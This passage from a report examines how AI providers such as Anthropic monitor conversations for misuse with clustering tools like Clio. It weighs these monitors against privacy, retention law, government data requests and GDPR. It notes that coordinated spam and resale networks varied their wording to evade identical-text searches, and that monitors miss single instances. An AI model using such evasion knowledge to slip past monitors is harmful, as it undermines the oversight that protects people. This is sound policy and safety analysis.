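Clio also found misuse that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found people reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past a search for identical text, but Clio could still group their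 conversations by meaning.

Nobody knows how many networks Clio missed, so these successes don't show what share it catches. It works best for large-scale misuse. If the minimum cluster size were 20, the tout's five accounts would be filtered out before any analyst saw them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse.

It can also help correct other monitors. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning conversations were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Among the disagreements, the researchers found several types of false alarm, including help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The recruiter who blamed résumés for a ban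 was describing the same kind of mistake by a different company's monitor. A provider can look for such mistakes in cluster summaries before its staff read anyone's conversation.

### From a cluster back to an account

To ban someone, Anthropic has to know which account a conversation came from. For safety work, it therefore runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final audit, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The privacy test described above was run with all four measures in place, so its result doesn't apply to this version. The main protection is that few people have access.

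Tamkin and colleagues describe investigating suspicious clusters in stages. Before the 2024 US elections, staff reviewed clusters of political conversations. For some clusters, they ran Clio again, then did a limited review of the conversations themselves, and removed accounts where that review confirmed a violation. A small group of designated staff reads the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't punish anyone automatically because of a cluster. But the paper doesn't specify how suspicious a cluster must be before someone opens a conversation. A provider could require a written reason for opening one, limit the first look to a few conversations, and require a second person's approval to see names or payment details.

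In 2025, Anthropic used Clio to find broad patterns, hierarchical summaries to review single accounts, and human investigators to examine the most severe misuse. Brown and colleagues have since built the online monitor described earlier, which clusters requests as they arrive.

Tools for removing personal details have improved too. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small, downloadable model that finds and masks personal information in text. A provider could apply such a filter before storing a record. But masking can remove evidence, since the name of a person under surveillance may show that the work is harmful. It might be better to replace each name with a consistent code, so that a monitor can tell that six requests concern the same person without seeing the name.

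### Who else can get the logs

Once a log exists, other people can demand it for reasons unrelated to misuse. In May 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and API traffic, but not customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The court later ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified chats.

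A court can therefore override a promise to delete data after 30 days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention rules both make an exception for legal duties. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data, where legally possible and appropriate.

Governments also ask for data. OpenAI (2026) tells them that it will disclose data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or physical safety. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of requests for the first half of 2026, and the company has published comparable figures for late 2024 and late 2025:

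| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data, such as names and payment details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as prompts and responses | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. More people use ChatGPT than in 2024, and more police officers know that they can ask for its logs, so the figures don't show that any one user faces a greater risk. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests, affecting 84 accounts, but disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. The counts exclude US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges, and referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

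Short retention gives less protection against governments than it seems to. US law lets an agency ask a company to keep data for 90 days while the agency gets the legal authority to see it. If the request arrives on the last day of a 30-day retention period, the company keeps the conversation for about four months in total. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

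### What identity checks cost

The table also shows a privacy risk of identity checks. Governments ask OpenAI for account data about four times as often as for content, and a provider that verifies its users has more account data to hand over. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) reports growing scrutiny of the near-total lack of identity infrastructure around the most capable models. Building that infrastructure would help detect misuse, but it would also link the requests logged for each account to a named person.

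Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee may want to know how to report a crime by their manager, or someone may be planning to leave a violent partner. If a provider demands a passport, such people may decide not to ask, and the false-positive rate will not count them. Identity documents are also valuable to thieves, especially when stored with records of private conversations.

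A provider could limit identity checks to the most dangerous capabilities. It could also have a separate company inspect the identity documents and issue a code that is always the same for the same person. The provider could then recognise a second account or a banned user without learning anyone's name. Investigations would be harder because the provider couldn't look up a suspect's employer or criminal connections. The separate company would also have to resist the same thieves and court orders as a provider that held the documents itself.

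### Testing one design against European law

Providers mostly agree that they need evidence from more than one interaction, but they disagree about who should hold it. As Gogia summarized it in August, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position for large customers. Consumers have no such choice, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* confirms that OpenAI's scheme doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

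Civil-liberties groups' first concern is that keeping the records at all is dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group, warned that the order in the *New York Times* case threatened users' privacy and set a precedent for other lawsuits. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, accepted that detecting threats can be a legitimate interest. But it expects a company to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh that interest. The opinion covers AI models in general and doesn't settle how long a provider may keep conversations to find misuse.

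CX Today reports that companies considered Anthropic's 30-day rule incompatible with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because the GDPR sets no fixed number of days. It requires a specific purpose, no more data than that purpose needs, and a fair balance with people's rights, so whether a 30-day rule complies depends on how it is designed.

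A provider might keep the full text of every conversation for 30 days, group similar requests across accounts, and let its staff read what the monitor flags. Its stated purpose might be to detect cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. That purpose is specific enough to judge the rest of the design by, whereas "safety" alone could justify almost anything. It also means the provider can't later reuse the logs to train a model or choose advertisements just because it already has them.

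Necessity is harder to show. In Brown and colleagues' test, evidence from other accounts helped the monitor catch more campaigns without increasing wrongful refusals. This supports comparing accounts, but not keeping everything. Their monitor needs only the centre of each cluster and its most suspicious requests, so the provider could keep the text of suspicious requests and a small random sample, and discard the rest.

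Under the narrower design, investigators could lose useful evidence. The evidence against the dating-app studio included ordinary developer documents that a monitor might never have flagged. The provider would have to show that cases like this are common or serious enough to justify storing everyone's text. A selection of published cases isn't enough to show that they are common.

Whether monitoring is proportionate depends on how it affects innocent people. Staff would read some harmless conversations, which seems defensible when the aim is to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons. But conversations reveal people's health, religion and politics. The GDPR protects such data more strictly, and a legitimate interest isn't enough by itself to justify processing it. The provider would need another legal ground, or a way to remove these details before storage.

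Human reviewers intrude on users' privacy, but they also protect users from fully automated decisions. The GDPR restricts such decisions when they seriously affect people, and a ban that stops someone from working could qualify. A provider therefore can't solve its privacy problem just by removing the reviewers, but it could have them read the relevant excerpt first, without the user's name, and open the rest only if the excerpt leaves real doubt.

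The design as described would probably fail the necessity test, because the provider keeps far more text than the monitor needs. The version that keeps only suspicious requests and a small sample has a better chance of passing, as long as a separate legal ground covers the sensitive data and the provider tells users about the monitoring.

### What each safeguard costs in detection

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What detection loses |
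|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Large leaks and later demands for old data | Slow campaigns and their earliest steps |
| Narrow summaries | Staff and thieves learning irrelevant details | Evidence the summary left out, and a way to check it |
| Access logs | Staff reading conversations without a reason | Almost nothing |
| Outside audit | Broken promises that users can't see | Almost nothing, but the auditors may need access |
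| Processing the provider can't read | Curious staff and demands sent to the provider | Human investigation, unless the customer helps |

An investigation can need records that are several weeks old. In the 2025 espionage campaign, up to 24 days passed between the first confirmed attack and the day Anthropic finished mapping the operation. Strict deletion after 14 days could have erased the first records before investigators finished, while a 30-day limit would have left them about six days to spare. A provider can reduce this problem by exempting flagged accounts from deletion, as Anthropic does for covered models, but it can't recover records deleted before it flagged the account.

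Summaries limit what reviewers see, but a mistake in a summary is hard to correct once the original has been deleted. It therefore seems better to show reviewers only the summary at first and keep the encrypted original for a short time, so that someone can check it before banning a user.

Access logs are worth having in almost any design because they take so few resources to keep. Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens retained data from covered models, and reviewers can't alter the log. This deters snooping only if someone examines the log. It doesn't protect against a court order, since a lawful disclosure would be recorded as another entry.

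Outside auditors can check privacy claims that users can't verify themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes an arrangement in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. A privacy audit would also have to check whether logs are deleted on time, whether reviewers had good reasons to open conversations, and whether anyone used the data for another purpose. Auditors can test deletion with artificial accounts, without reading real users' messages.

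Processing that the provider can't read gives the strongest privacy protection but probably weakens detection the most, especially when the customer is the one misusing the agent. A provider could measure the loss by running its monitor on the same test traffic twice, once with the full text and once with only the records the sealed system would keep, and comparing recall at the same false-positive rate. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement includes such a comparison.
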